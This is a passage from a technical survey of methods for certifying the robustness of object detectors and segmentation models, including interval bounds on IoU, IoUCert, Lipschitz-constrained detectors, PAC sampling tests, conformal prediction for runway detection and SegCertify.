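The "vanilla" method applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. For example, if the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of the predicted box can lie up to 10 pixels from the true edge, the overlap is at least 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and the predicted box covers at most 120 × 120 = 14,400. The union is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the overlap, so interval arithmetic limits it to 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000. The lower limit on the IoU is 6,400/18,000, or about 0.36.

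No real box has an IoU that low. The calculation combines the overlap of the smallest possible box with the area of the largest one, the same error IBP makes with neurons A and B. The true minimum is 0.64, for the 80-by-80 box. At a threshold of 0.5, the vanilla bound would reject a safe box.

The exact bound treats the IoU as a single function of the four coordinates. Noémie Cohen and colleagues used its derivatives to show that the IoU always rises as an edge approaches its true position and falls as the edge moves away, wherever the other three edges are. If an edge is outside the true box, moving it further out lowers the IoU because it adds to the union and leaves the overlap unchanged. If an edge is inside the true box, moving it outwards increases the overlap, but it also increases the area outside the true box if the predicted box is taller than the true one. The derivative shows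 that the gain in overlap always outweighs the added area, so the IoU still rises.

A function that rises to a single peak and then falls is lowest at one end of any interval, so the minimum must be at one of the corners that median smoothing also checks.

The bound is exact only for the four given edge intervals. A single change to the image moves all four edges, so the worst combination of positions within those intervals may be one that no image in the perturbation set produces.

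### Results on runway images

The main experiment used 40 synthetic images, each 256 by 256 pixels, of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. The detector was a small network with three convolutional layers and a few other layers, and it output only the four coordinates of a box. The table gives the share of boxes that kept an IoU of at least 0.5 under every perturbation in the set, based on intervals computed with CROWN.

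| Perturbation | Size in grey levels | Vanilla bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise, 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise, 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The percentages fit 36 images rather than 40 (97.2% is 35 out of 36), so four images seem to be missing from the results. The grey levels are correct if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is the usual convention.

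The exact bound makes a large difference, and its running time is negligible compared with the verifier's. The choice of verifier matters just as much. At white noise of 0.0004, a less compute-intensive hybrid of CROWN and IBP certified 8.3% of the boxes with the exact bound. Pure IBP never certified any.

"White noise" here means that every pixel value can change independently by up to the stated amount, in whichever way is worst (an l-infinity perturbation set). The largest amount in the table is 0.2 grey levels. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so an attacker who edits the file must change some value by at least one level, which is five times that amount and outside the certified range. The certificate would matter for an attack on the light or the sensor signal before the camera rounds it.

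Median smoothing covers a larger set of perturbations. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, and changing each by 0.0008 gives an l2 norm of 0.35. All of the white noise in the table therefore fits within the l2 radius of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certified for YOLOv3. They certified far fewer objects, but they used a full detector on everyday scenes.

Brightness is easier to verify because the attacker controls a single number instead of changing 196,608 values independently. Even so, when Noémie Cohen and colleagues analysed images from one approach to the runway, they could not rule out that a brightness change of half a grey level would cause failure in the images taken furthest away. In one of these, the worst-case IoU was as low as 0.34. They call the network a toy model and suggest either adding a separate safety net or taking the bounds into account during training.

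### What the proof leaves out

VerifIoU's theorem assumes that the candidate box with the highest objectness score still has the highest score under every perturbation, which may not hold in a real detector. The test networks did not need this assumption because they output a single box and no score. Since they always output a box, they could never fail to report a runway, so the results cover the box's position but not whether the detector finds the object.

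The proof also doesn't cover NMS or scenes with several objects. The true box must stay fixed, which rules out perturbations such as camera rotation that move the runway within the image.

According to *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), Elboher and colleagues (2024) instead encode the IoU calculation into the network as extra layers, so an existing verifier can bound it directly. This could in principle preserve the link between the four edges, which VerifIoU loses. But the resulting bounds are loose, according to *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), because verifiers handle the maximum, minimum and division operations poorly. Liu and colleagues say the method also ignores NMS.

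### A verifier for SSD and YOLO

*IoUCert* removes the assumption about the top candidate. Brückner and colleagues, at Imperial College London and the company Safe Intelligence, built it for detectors such as SSD and the earlier versions of YOLO. These detectors start from a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors, and predict how far the object's centre, width and height differ from those of each anchor.

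The verifier computes a lower and upper limit for every candidate's score. It keeps each candidate whose upper limit exceeds the highest lower limit, because any of these could have the highest score. For example, if one candidate's score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, it keeps both. The image counts as robust only if every remaining candidate has the correct label and a high enough IoU and score. If the answer is unclear, the verifier splits the problem and repeats the calculation.

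Brückner and colleagues also improved the conversion to IoU. Suppose the verifier has shown that a 100-by-100 box can shift its centre by up to 5 pixels in each direction, and that its width and height can each change by up to 10. Each edge can then move by up to 10 pixels, 5 from the shift and 5 from the change in width or height. VerifIoU would start from these edge limits and allow an 80-by-80 box, with an IoU of 0.64. But the width and height never fall below 90, so the worst possible box is 90 by 90, with an IoU of 0.81. *IoUCert* searches only the boxes that satisfy the limits on centre and size. The worst of these is always one of 169 combinations of coordinates, which the verifier checks one by one.

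In tests on SSD, this made the IoU ranges more than 50% narrower than VerifIoU's method did, but it hardly changed overall performance. The tighter bound avoids much of the splitting but takes longer to compute, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The progress over VerifIoU therefore seems to come mostly from branch and bound and from the treatment of candidates.

The largest model was an SSD with 11.3 million parameters. Brückner and colleagues trained it and a small version of YOLOv3, with 8.7 million parameters, to find runways in images of 128 by 128 pixels. They replaced max pooling layers with average pooling, which is easier to verify but slightly reduced precision. The table shows how many of 50 images were robust to brightness changes and the mean verification time per image.

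| Brightness strength | SSD: robust images | SSD: time | YOLOv3-tiny: robust images | YOLOv3-tiny: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 405 s | 50 | 108 s |
| 0.1 | 40 | 731 s | 50 | 191 s |
| 0.3 | 9 | 458 s | 42 | 381 s |
| 0.5 | 0 | 222 s | 40 | 593 s |

If the strength is a fraction of the full range from black to white, 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, many times more than in the VerifIoU experiments. The YOLOv3 model was also robust to horizontal motion blur in almost every image. The detector had handled all 50 images correctly to begin with, so 40 out of 50 is not a certified accuracy of 80% over a whole test set.

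The verifier proved that the detector could fail on nearly all of the images it did not verify as robust in these tests. It ran out of time on only three, all for SSD at a strength of 0.5. Proving failures is a clear advantage over median smoothing and VerifIoU, where an object without a certificate may still be safe. A developer can also inspect the counterexample to see what went wrong. In one, the perturbation reduced the IoU of a runway box from 0.89 to 0.11.

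Brückner and colleagues found that a YOLOv3 model for 128-by-128 images was much more accurate than one for 64-by-64 images but less robust. At a strength of 0.8, the higher-resolution model was robust on 23 images and the lower-resolution model on 36. Chiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with smoothing.

The main limitation is that a single number controls the strength of each of these perturbations. A verifier can split that number's range into small pieces until it has an answer, but it can't do that for 49,152 pixel values that change independently. The results are therefore evidence about lighting and blur, not about an attacker who can edit individual pixels. *IoUCert* also assumes one object per image, so it leaves out NMS and competition between objects.

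### Why verifiers stop at small detectors

The detection benchmark in VNN-COMP shows roughly the scale at which verifiers compete. It uses a version of YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network replaces the main body of the detector (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The modified detector takes a 52-by-52-pixel image and proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, or 845 in all.

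The task is to prove that, under any perturbation in the set, at least one box still predicts the object with a confidence above a threshold. This guarantee is useful against missed objects, but it applies only to the raw output, before NMS. Brückner and colleagues object that the competition's queries test particular anchors and class predictions rather than the whole detector. Using their own criterion, which includes the IoU, they verified that this network was robust on 47 of 50 images at a brightness strength of 0.1, in an average of 24 seconds.

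Practical detectors are far larger. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network with a 640 by 640 colour image. As a rough calculation, such an image has 1.23 million values, so a formula that bounds one neuron in terms of the input can have 1.23 million coefficients, or 4.9 MB at four bytes each. A million neurons would need 4,900 GB. Real tools save memory in early layers, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, but the patches grow with depth.

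The estimate presumably refers to linear bounds like CROWN's. IBP stores only two numbers per neuron, so it would fit on an ordinary graphics card, but its bounds would be far too wide to certify anything on a normally trained network.

Certified training is a way around this. During training, the developer computes IBP limits for each image and penalises the network for its worst output within them, as well as its output on the clean image. The network learns weights that keep these limits narrow, so IBP, which takes little compute, can then certify it. Lébé and colleagues report that Nirala and Sarkar (2025) trained a YOLOv2-based runway detector this way and certified it against l-infinity perturbations on crops of 128 by 128 pixels. Brückner and colleagues count it among the methods that have worked only on toy models.

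VerifIoU's exact bound would suit this kind of training because it is quick to compute. Noémie Cohen and colleagues proposed using it to balance the IoU on clean images against the guaranteed IoU, but left this for future work.

Small inputs are a serious restriction. A vehicle that is 40 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image is only 8 pixels wide after the image shrinks to 128. Cropping keeps the object at full size, but then the detector has to scan the frame crop by crop, or another component has to find the right region first. A proof about the crop doesn't cover that component. Many newer detectors use attention layers or predict boxes without anchors, and Brückner and colleagues describe both as still very difficult for verifiers.

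### Limiting the slope of every layer

LipSSD, a detector built by Lébé and colleagues, avoids the computation that verification requires by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant in its design. This constant is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply, so fifteen layers that can each double a perturbation could together magnify it 32,768 times. If no layer has a constant above 1, neither does the whole network.

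For a convolution or any other linear layer, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch an input in any direction. Dividing the weights by this value would enforce the limit, but the layer would then shrink inputs in most other directions, and after many layers little of the training signal would remain. Lébé and colleagues instead keep all singular values close to 1, so that each layer acts more like a rotation. They also replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups and doesn't set any of them to zero. A variant called SLipSSD rescales the layers, which improves accuracy but also increases the constant.

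The table compares the two with ordinary SSD, without adversarial training. It gives mAP@50 on clean images, under an attack on box positions, and under an attack meant to make objects vanish. KITTI is a dataset of driving scenes, and LARD is the runway dataset that the verification experiments also used. The attack budgets are measured in the l2 norm.

| Dataset and budget | Detector | Clean | Position attack | Vanishing attack |
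|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

How much clean accuracy LipSSD loses depends heavily on the dataset. It loses 22 points on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, but only 3 on KITTI and almost none on LARD, where the only class is "runway". Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on datasets like Pascal VOC. The constraints also rule out starting from pretrained weights, which normally help, and this may contribute to the loss. Training takes about twice as long as for SSD, but the detector is no slower at inference.

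The KITTI results are impressive, but on LARD the position attack still removes most of LipSSD's accuracy, even with a very small budget. The images in both tests measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and brightening a whole image by one grey level changes it by about 7 in l2 norm, seven times the attacker's budget. The runways in LARD are usually very small in the image, so shifting the predicted box by a few pixels is enough to bring the IoU below 0.5.

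After adversarial training, SLipSSD led SSD by 15 points under an attack that changes labels, at a budget of 5.0. It did slightly worse than SSD against the two attacks used in training, scoring 13.2 to SSD's 16.8 on one and 31.9 to SSD's 33.3 on the other.

None of these numbers is a certificate. The slope argument that certifies a classifier could protect LipSSD's class scores for each candidate box, but not the box's position, because the layers that compute the coordinates are unconstrained. Those layers still have a finite Lipschitz constant that one could calculate after training, but nothing in the training keeps it small, so the resulting bounds would probably be too wide to guarantee a useful IoU.

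If a developer could constrain the box layers without losing too much accuracy, the Lipschitz constant would give an interval for each predicted offset, and *IoUCert*'s last step could turn these intervals into a worst-case IoU. This would avoid the 2,000 passes of median smoothing and the memory use of CROWN, although the proof would still have to account for NMS. According to Lébé and colleagues, researchers have explored Lipschitz certificates for classification and segmentation but not yet for detection.

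## What does random testing guarantee about an unmodified detector?

Random testing can show, with a stated confidence, that an unmodified detector still finds an object under all but a small fraction of random perturbations. It works on detectors too large for formal verifiers, and the detector runs at its normal speed afterwards. However, it offers little protection against an attacker.

Liu and colleagues believe they are the first to verify original detection networks at a practical scale. They test whole YOLO models, including NMS, for object disappearance, which occurs when no box in the detector's final output has the right label and an IoU of at least τ with the true box. They set τ to 0.5 or 0.7.

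The guarantee is a PAC property of one object in one image. The tester chooses a distribution of perturbations, an error rate α and a confidence 1 − β. The aim is to establish, with confidence at least 1 − β, that

P(some final box has the right label and an IoU of at least τ) ≥ 1 − α,

where P is the probability over random perturbations of the image. At most a fraction α of the perturbations may make the object disappear. The tester's chance of certifying an object that fails more often than that is at most β.

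### Estimating the range of outputs

In the main experiments, every pixel value changes independently by a uniformly random amount of up to one or two grey levels. A YOLO model with a 640 by 640 input can output 25,200 candidate boxes. Each has four coordinates, an objectness score and 80 class probabilities, which makes about 2.1 million numbers in total. The method first estimates a range for each of these numbers.

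1. Run the network on 30,000 noisy copies of the image. For every output, record the largest deviation from its value on the clean image.
2. Run the network on 5,000 fresh copies. Multiply all the recorded deviations by one common factor, the smallest for which the ranges contain every output in the new batch.

The guarantee comes from the second step. A theorem about optimisation with randomly sampled constraints gives the number of fresh copies, N, that the tester needs. With confidence 1 − β, the ranges then contain the network's whole output for at least a fraction 1 − α of all perturbations:

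N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the first term is 1,381.6 and the last is 1,059.7, so the tester needs 2,444 copies.

This number does not depend on the size of the network or the image, because the second batch determines only one unknown, the common factor. With d unknowns, the last two terms would be d times as large. Liu and colleagues calculate that estimating every output's range separately would take about a billion copies.

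For a single unknown, the formula overestimates the number of copies needed. The chance that N random draws all miss the worst 1% of outcomes is at most 0.99 to the power N, which drops below 0.001 at N = 688.

### Carrying the guarantee through NMS

The second part of the method checks that NMS leaves a correct box in the final output for every combination of values within the estimated ranges. Liu and colleagues look for a candidate box that meets two conditions across the whole region:

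- It always has the right label, a score above the detector's cut-off of 0.25, and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
- Every candidate that could delete it also has an IoU of at least τ with the true box whenever it could do so. To delete it, a candidate needs the same label, an equal or higher score, and an IoU of at least 0.45 with it.

If one such candidate exists, the object cannot disappear for any output in the region. NMS keeps either this candidate or another box that deletes it, and by the second condition that other box is also correct, so the proof holds whichever box NMS keeps.

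Suppose candidate A on a truck has a score between 0.80 and 0.90, candidate B has a score between 0.78 and 0.86, and the two boxes overlap heavily. NMS could keep either box and delete the other. If B's IoU with the true box never falls below 0.6, keeping B instead of A is harmless at τ = 0.5. If B's IoU could fall to 0.4, A fails the second condition because NMS might replace a correct box with an incorrect one.

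Liu and colleagues compute the lowest possible IoUs with Gurobi, an optimisation program. Ratios are awkward for such a program, so they use it to check whether the intersection minus t times the union can be negative, and narrow the range of t by repeated halving. This takes an average of 4.9 seconds per object, because most candidates are ruled out early as unable to reach the cut-off score or have the right label. The NMS check involves no sampling, so it doesn't add to the error rate.

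Liu and colleagues also show how to change the conditions to rule out false boxes or wrong labels instead. They tested the false-box version on only ten images, too few to show how well it works.

### Removing outputs that cannot occur

The ranges treat the 2.1 million outputs as independent, so the region includes many combinations that the network never produces. If the object disappears in one of these, the NMS check fails even though the network can't produce that failure. The third part of the method therefore estimates how far the failing combination is from the nearest real output, removes a ball of that radius from the region, and repeats the check.

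The distance is hard to estimate from samples. With so many outputs, the result for one noisy copy can be far from the results for all the others, although it is itself a real output. Liu and colleagues measure this effect first. For each of 3,000 real outputs, they find the nearest and furthest of ten others and divide the nearest distance by the difference between the two. They call the largest of these ratios C. They then compare the suspicious combination with 2,000 new outputs. If the nearest is at distance B and the furthest at distance A, their estimate is

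(B − C(A − B))/(1 + 2C), or zero if this is negative.

Suppose C is 4. If the distances range from 30 to 31, the estimate is (30 − 4)/9, or about 2.9, and the method removes a ball of that radius. If they range from 9 to 12, the estimate is zero and the method reports the object as unsafe, meaning it could not rule out a failure. Unlike *IoUCert*, the method does not produce an image that makes the detector fail.

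Each round of removal weakens the guarantee slightly. Liu and colleagues set both α and β to 0.0099 and allow one round, after which the error rate is 2% and the confidence is 98%. This takes a total of 37,000 noisy copies for each object.

### Results on full YOLO models

Liu and colleagues tested eight models (the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11) on 100 COCO images with 527 objects. To check the certificates, they drew a million further perturbations for each object. The table gives results for three of the models at τ = 0.5, with the numbers of certified objects calculated from the published rates.

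| Detector | Noise (grey levels) | Robust in the million-draw check | Certified | Certified but not robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 1 | 390 | 374 | 4 | 147 s |
| | 2 | 379 | 325 | 2 | 142 s |
| YOLOv8x | 1 | 385 | 366 | 0 | 132 s |
| | 2 | 370 | 333 | 1 | 129 s |
| YOLOv5m | 1 | 354 | 345 | 5 | 44 s |
| | 2 | 344 | 319 | 1 | 43 s |

The method certifies most of the objects that are robust to random noise. Many of the objects that failed the million-draw check are probably ones the detector misses even in the clean image, since doubling the noise adds only 11 failures for YOLO11x. The third part of the method raised the guaranteed IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and noise level.

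These networks are much larger than any in the previous section, and the shares are far higher than the 16% certified recall of median smoothing, but the noise is very weak. Liu and colleagues write that they did not use stronger noise because it made the networks so fragile that a few samples were enough to find failures. They also tested 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, with noise of less than one grey level, and every certified object passed the check.

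Brückner and colleagues call the certificates unsound, even for small networks. In formal verification, a sound method never certifies an input that has a counterexample, but a PAC guarantee allows such inputs by design. Liu and colleagues seem to disagree about small networks, for which they describe a variant that they consider sound.

A much simpler test would support the same statement. A tester could run the complete detector, including NMS, on random noisy copies and check whether each final output contains a correct box. If 194 copies in a row pass, the tester can claim with 98% confidence that the error rate is at most 2%. If all 37,000 copies pass, that upper bound falls to about 0.01% at the same confidence.

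Liu and colleagues write that plain sampling would need more than 11 million copies. That figure comes from treating the IoU of each of the 25,200 candidates as a separate unknown, but their definition only requires the final output to contain a correct box. Their region has some advantages, since one region works for every object in the image and the check also rejects objects because of bad outputs that no sample produced. This extra caution may be useful, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee their theorem gives.

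### Random noise and an attacker

If one in a million random perturbations makes a vehicle disappear, a test with 2,444 randomly perturbed copies has a 99.8% chance of including none of these perturbations. The certificate would still be correct, because one in a million is far below the 1% tolerance. But an attacker who knows the network can find one of these perturbations by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to lower the detector's score.

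A tester could ask for a stricter error rate, but showing with 99.9% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 6.9 million copies without a failure. Even that many may be far too few, because harmful perturbations can be much rarer.

A simple model shows how rarely random noise comes close to the effect of an attack. Suppose a detector's score changes in proportion to each of the 1.23 million values in a 640 by 640 colour image, and all the values matter equally. An attacker shifts every value by one grey level in the direction that lowers the score. Random noise of the same maximum size raises the score through some values and lowers it through others, so the effects mostly cancel. The attacker's effect is 1,920 times the standard deviation of the random effect, and the chance that a random draw has even 1% of the attacker's effect is less than one in 10⁸⁰. Real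 detectors are more complex, but the same cancellation makes random noise a poor test of how they respond to an attack.

Liu and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. They compared their guaranteed IoUs with the IoUs that remained after projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps. The mean gap was 0.39 to 0.53, depending on the model and settings, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for a baseline that used a million random samples. They interpret the smaller gap as evidence of a more accurate bound.

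These bounds probably lie above the IoU under attack for most objects, whereas a worst-case bound would have to lie below it. The baseline is essentially the lowest IoU in a million random draws, and the region-based bound is generally lower because it also covers outputs that no sample produced. If the lower of the two bounds is closer to the result of the attack, the attack has probably pushed the IoU below both. With a gap of 0.5 between the bound and the IoU under attack, an object with a guaranteed IoU of 0.8 would have an IoU of 0.3 under attack and would count as having disappeared.

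Median smoothing covers every perturbation within its radius, including the one an optimiser would find, but only for the smoothed detector. PAC testing covers nearly all random perturbations, and these can be larger than the ones smoothing covers. Uniform noise of up to one grey level on a 640 by 640 colour image has a typical l2 length of 2.5, about seven times the radius that Chiang and colleagues certified.

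Liu and colleagues estimate that randomized smoothing would need 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255. The number is this large only because they assume noise with a standard deviation of one-sixth of the radius. If the standard deviation equaled the radius, 23 samples could be enough at the same 98% confidence, provided the results all agreed.

They aim for robustness to realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, and do not claim to protect against attackers. They argue that demanding complete robustness often makes a network much less accurate. This position is reasonable when nobody is trying to fool the camera.

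### Conformal prediction

A PAC test covers perturbed copies of an image whose true box the tester already knows. An operator also needs to know how far off the predicted box might be in a new image. For this, conformal prediction measures the detector's errors on held-out images, called the calibration set, and adds a margin based on those errors to each new box.

To set a margin for the left edge of a box, the developer measures how far the true edge lies outside the predicted one in each calibration image. With 999 images and an accepted error rate of 7.5%, the margin is the 925th smallest of these errors. The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most 7.5%.

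A box has four edges, and an error on any of them can leave part of the object outside. The usual solution allows each edge a quarter of the total error rate, so a 30% rate for the box allows 7.5% per edge. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that this correction is conservative but needs no assumption about how the four errors are related. Methods that estimate this relationship can give smaller margins, but they may be more sensitive to a change in the data.

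Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied this method to small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 trained on the LARD runway dataset. In their landing system, the detector's box determines which part of the image the next stage searches for the runway's corners. The system uses these corners to estimate the aircraft's position. The estimate becomes unreliable if the box cuts off two corners, so the box should contain the whole runway.

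Zouzou and colleagues therefore introduced conformal mAP (C-mAP), which counts a box as correct only if its IoU is high enough and it contains the entire true box. They set the total error rate to 30%, so at least 70% of the boxes should contain the runway. They compared a fixed margin in pixels with one proportional to the box's size.

| Detector | Margin | Boxes containing the runway | Mean margin per side | mAP | C-mAP |
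|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | None | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6 | None | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7 | 52.7 |

Without added margins, both detectors had excellent mAP, but almost none of their boxes contained the whole runway. With margins of around ten pixels, the boxes contained it in about three-quarters of the images, and mAP fell only slightly. All four versions exceeded the 70% target, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to the conservative correction for four edges.

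A one-in-four failure rate is far too high for landing an aircraft. The developer can choose a stricter target, but the margins must then grow to cover rarer, larger errors. The guarantee also applies only to predicted boxes that the developer has paired with a real runway. If the detector misses the runway completely, there is no box to enlarge. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) criticises earlier work for a similar gap, since that work evaluated only correctly classified objects of a single class.

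*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to missed objects and wrong labels. The first step is to choose the confidence threshold below which the detector discards boxes. The second is to choose, with that threshold fixed, the box margin and the size of a set of possible labels, such as "boat or plane". The method treats NMS as part of the detector and works with almost any model.

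Each choice builds on a rule called conformal risk control. The developer defines a loss between 0 and B, for example the share of real objects in an image that the detector misses, so that B is 1. The rule then selects the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the n calibration images + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added B allows for the worst possible result on the new image. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.1, the total loss on those images can be at most 99, which keeps the expected loss on a new image at or below 0.1. If the loss varies continuously with the setting, the expected loss is also at least 0.098, so the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. Andéol and colleagues had to extend this theory because the original rule tunes only one setting, whereas the right box margin depends on which boxes pass the confidence threshold.

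The rule requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. A loss based on the share of the true box that lies inside the predicted one meets this requirement, but a loss based on IoU does not, because enlarging a box can lower its IoU.

Conformal guarantees hold only on average over images. If a detector finds every object in nine images out of ten and none in the tenth, its average loss is 0.1. The tenth image might be the one taken in fog, so a developer who needs a guarantee for fog has to calibrate separately on foggy images.

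### When the new images are different

An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacked image is not a random draw from the same source as the calibration images. The margins reflect the detector's ordinary errors, and an attack can cause much larger ones. In the LARD experiments by Lébé and colleagues, a very small position attack removed almost all of ordinary SSD's accuracy. Even with a ten-pixel margin calibrated on clean images, the predicted box would probably not contain the runway in many of those cases.

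Moving a detector to a new theatre of operations breaks the assumption that conditions match those in calibration, even without an attack. If a developer calibrates a vehicle detector on images from a temperate region and a military unit deploys it in a desert, the terrain, light and camouflage all differ. The errors may be larger, and the developer can't tell by how much from the calibration images. Zouzou and colleagues list this dependence among the method's main limitations.

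The developer can restore the guarantee without retraining the detector by recalibrating on labelled images from the new theatre. However, such images may be scarce at the start of a deployment, when they matter most. They also have to be varied, because consecutive frames of one vehicle are not independent examples.

Researchers have developed versions of conformal prediction whose guarantees hold under attack, but apparently not yet for object detectors. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two: one by Gendler and colleagues (2021) that uses randomized smoothing to cover perturbations with a bounded l2 norm, and a 2024 method that uses formal verification. Zouzou and colleagues cite another, by Massena and colleagues (2025), that uses networks with a limited Lipschitz constant.

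A detector version could calibrate on worst-case errors. For each calibration image, the developer would compute the largest error that any perturbation in the set could cause at each edge, then choose the margin from these errors. The margin would hold for an attacked image as long as its clean version was exchangeable with the calibration images, so a new theatre would still break the guarantee.

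The worst-case errors would have to come from median smoothing or formal verification, so this approach would share the drawbacks and limits of those methods. If the worst-case error at an edge were infinite for more than about 7.5% of the calibration objects, the margin in the runway example would be infinite too. This seems likely for a detector like the smoothed YOLOv3, because its certificates often can't rule out that the object disappears.

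## How is a segmentation map certified pixel by pixel?

A segmentation model picks one label from a fixed list for every pixel, so a tester can treat it as a separate classifier for each pixel and apply randomized smoothing to all of them at once. Each pixel keeps its place in the image, so the tester doesn't have to match outputs between noisy copies, which is necessary with boxes. The standard method, SegCertify, proves the correct label for 88% of pixels in street scenes at an l2 radius of 0.17 and abstains on pixels it cannot certify. However, a distant vehicle covers so few pixels that it can be missing from a map even when a high share of the map's pixels is certified.

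### Why separate votes are not enough

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) introduced SegCertify in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. They first showed why two simpler ways to smooth a segmentation model fail.

One approach treats the whole segmentation map as a single label and takes a majority vote over the maps predicted for noisy copies of the image. Images in Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, measure 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million in total. Suppose every pixel gets its usual label on 99.9999% of the noisy copies, independently of the others. All the pixels get their usual labels at once on only 12% of the copies, so no map wins a majority and the method abstains on the whole image.

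The other approach is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius among them. A single unstable pixel then determines the result for the entire image. If a pixel on the edge of a car gets the label "car" on 51% of the noisy copies and "road" on the rest, the shared radius at σ = 0.25 is at most 0.006, even if the labels of the other two million pixels never change. If any pixel has no majority label, the shared radius is zero.

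The chances of error also add up across pixels. If each pixel's certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, about 2,100 certificates in one Cityscapes image could be wrong on average. For the whole map to hold with 99.9% confidence, each pixel's test must be far stricter.

### How SegCertify works

SegCertify fixes the radius in advance and leaves out the pixels that do not reach it. The user chooses a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1. A pixel receives a label only if that label appears on more than a share τ of noisy copies. All labelled pixels then have the same certified radius,

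R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ).

For τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674, so σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.17. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base model on 10 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent label at each pixel.
2. Run it on 100 fresh copies and count how often that label comes up at each pixel.
3. Compute a p-value for each pixel. This is the probability of a count at least that high if the label's true share were only τ.
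4. Label the pixels whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests, and abstain on the rest.

When all n copies agree, the p-value is τⁿ. With τ = 0.75 and an accepted error of 0.001, certifying one pixel takes 25 copies. For a whole Cityscapes image, the simplest correction is a union bound (Bonferroni correction), which divides the accepted error by the number of pixels, about two million. Each p-value must then be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which takes 75 copies. This is only three times as many as for one pixel, because the p-value shrinks exponentially as copies are added.

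The correction affects pixels more when their labels differ across the noisy copies. With 100 copies, a label must appear on at least 89 if only one pixel is tested, but on at least 98 if 2.1 million are. At 2.1 million pixels, the test will nearly always abstain on a pixel whose true rate of agreement is 90%, even though that is well above the threshold of 0.75. Using more copies would allow the test to certify that pixel.

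Fischer and colleagues reduce this loss slightly with the Holm correction. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on until one fails, where α is the accepted error. Each pixel that passes slightly loosens the threshold for the next. If four-fifths of the pixels in a Cityscapes image each get the same label in at least 98 copies, pixels that get the same label in 97 will pass too. The choice of correction hardly matters, because in most of the experiments the union bound would have raised abstentions by at most 0.3 percentage points.

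A user who can tolerate a few wrong certificates can also set an error budget. In simulations with a million pixels, allowing one error greatly reduced unnecessary abstentions.

The guarantee covers all labelled pixels at once, with 99.9% confidence in these experiments. Fischer and colleagues state their theorem for the model that abstains below τ, but their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that a certified label keeps more than half of the votes on the attacked image. If the label's share falls from 98% to 70%, the model abstains. An attacker within the radius therefore cannot change a certified "car" pixel to "road", but may be able to make the model abstain on it.

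An operator in the field has only the received image, which someone may already have altered. SegCertify is still useful because its guarantee covers every image within R of the received one. If the clean image is among them, every pixel certified on the received image has the label that would win the vote on the clean one.

### Results on Cityscapes and Pascal Context

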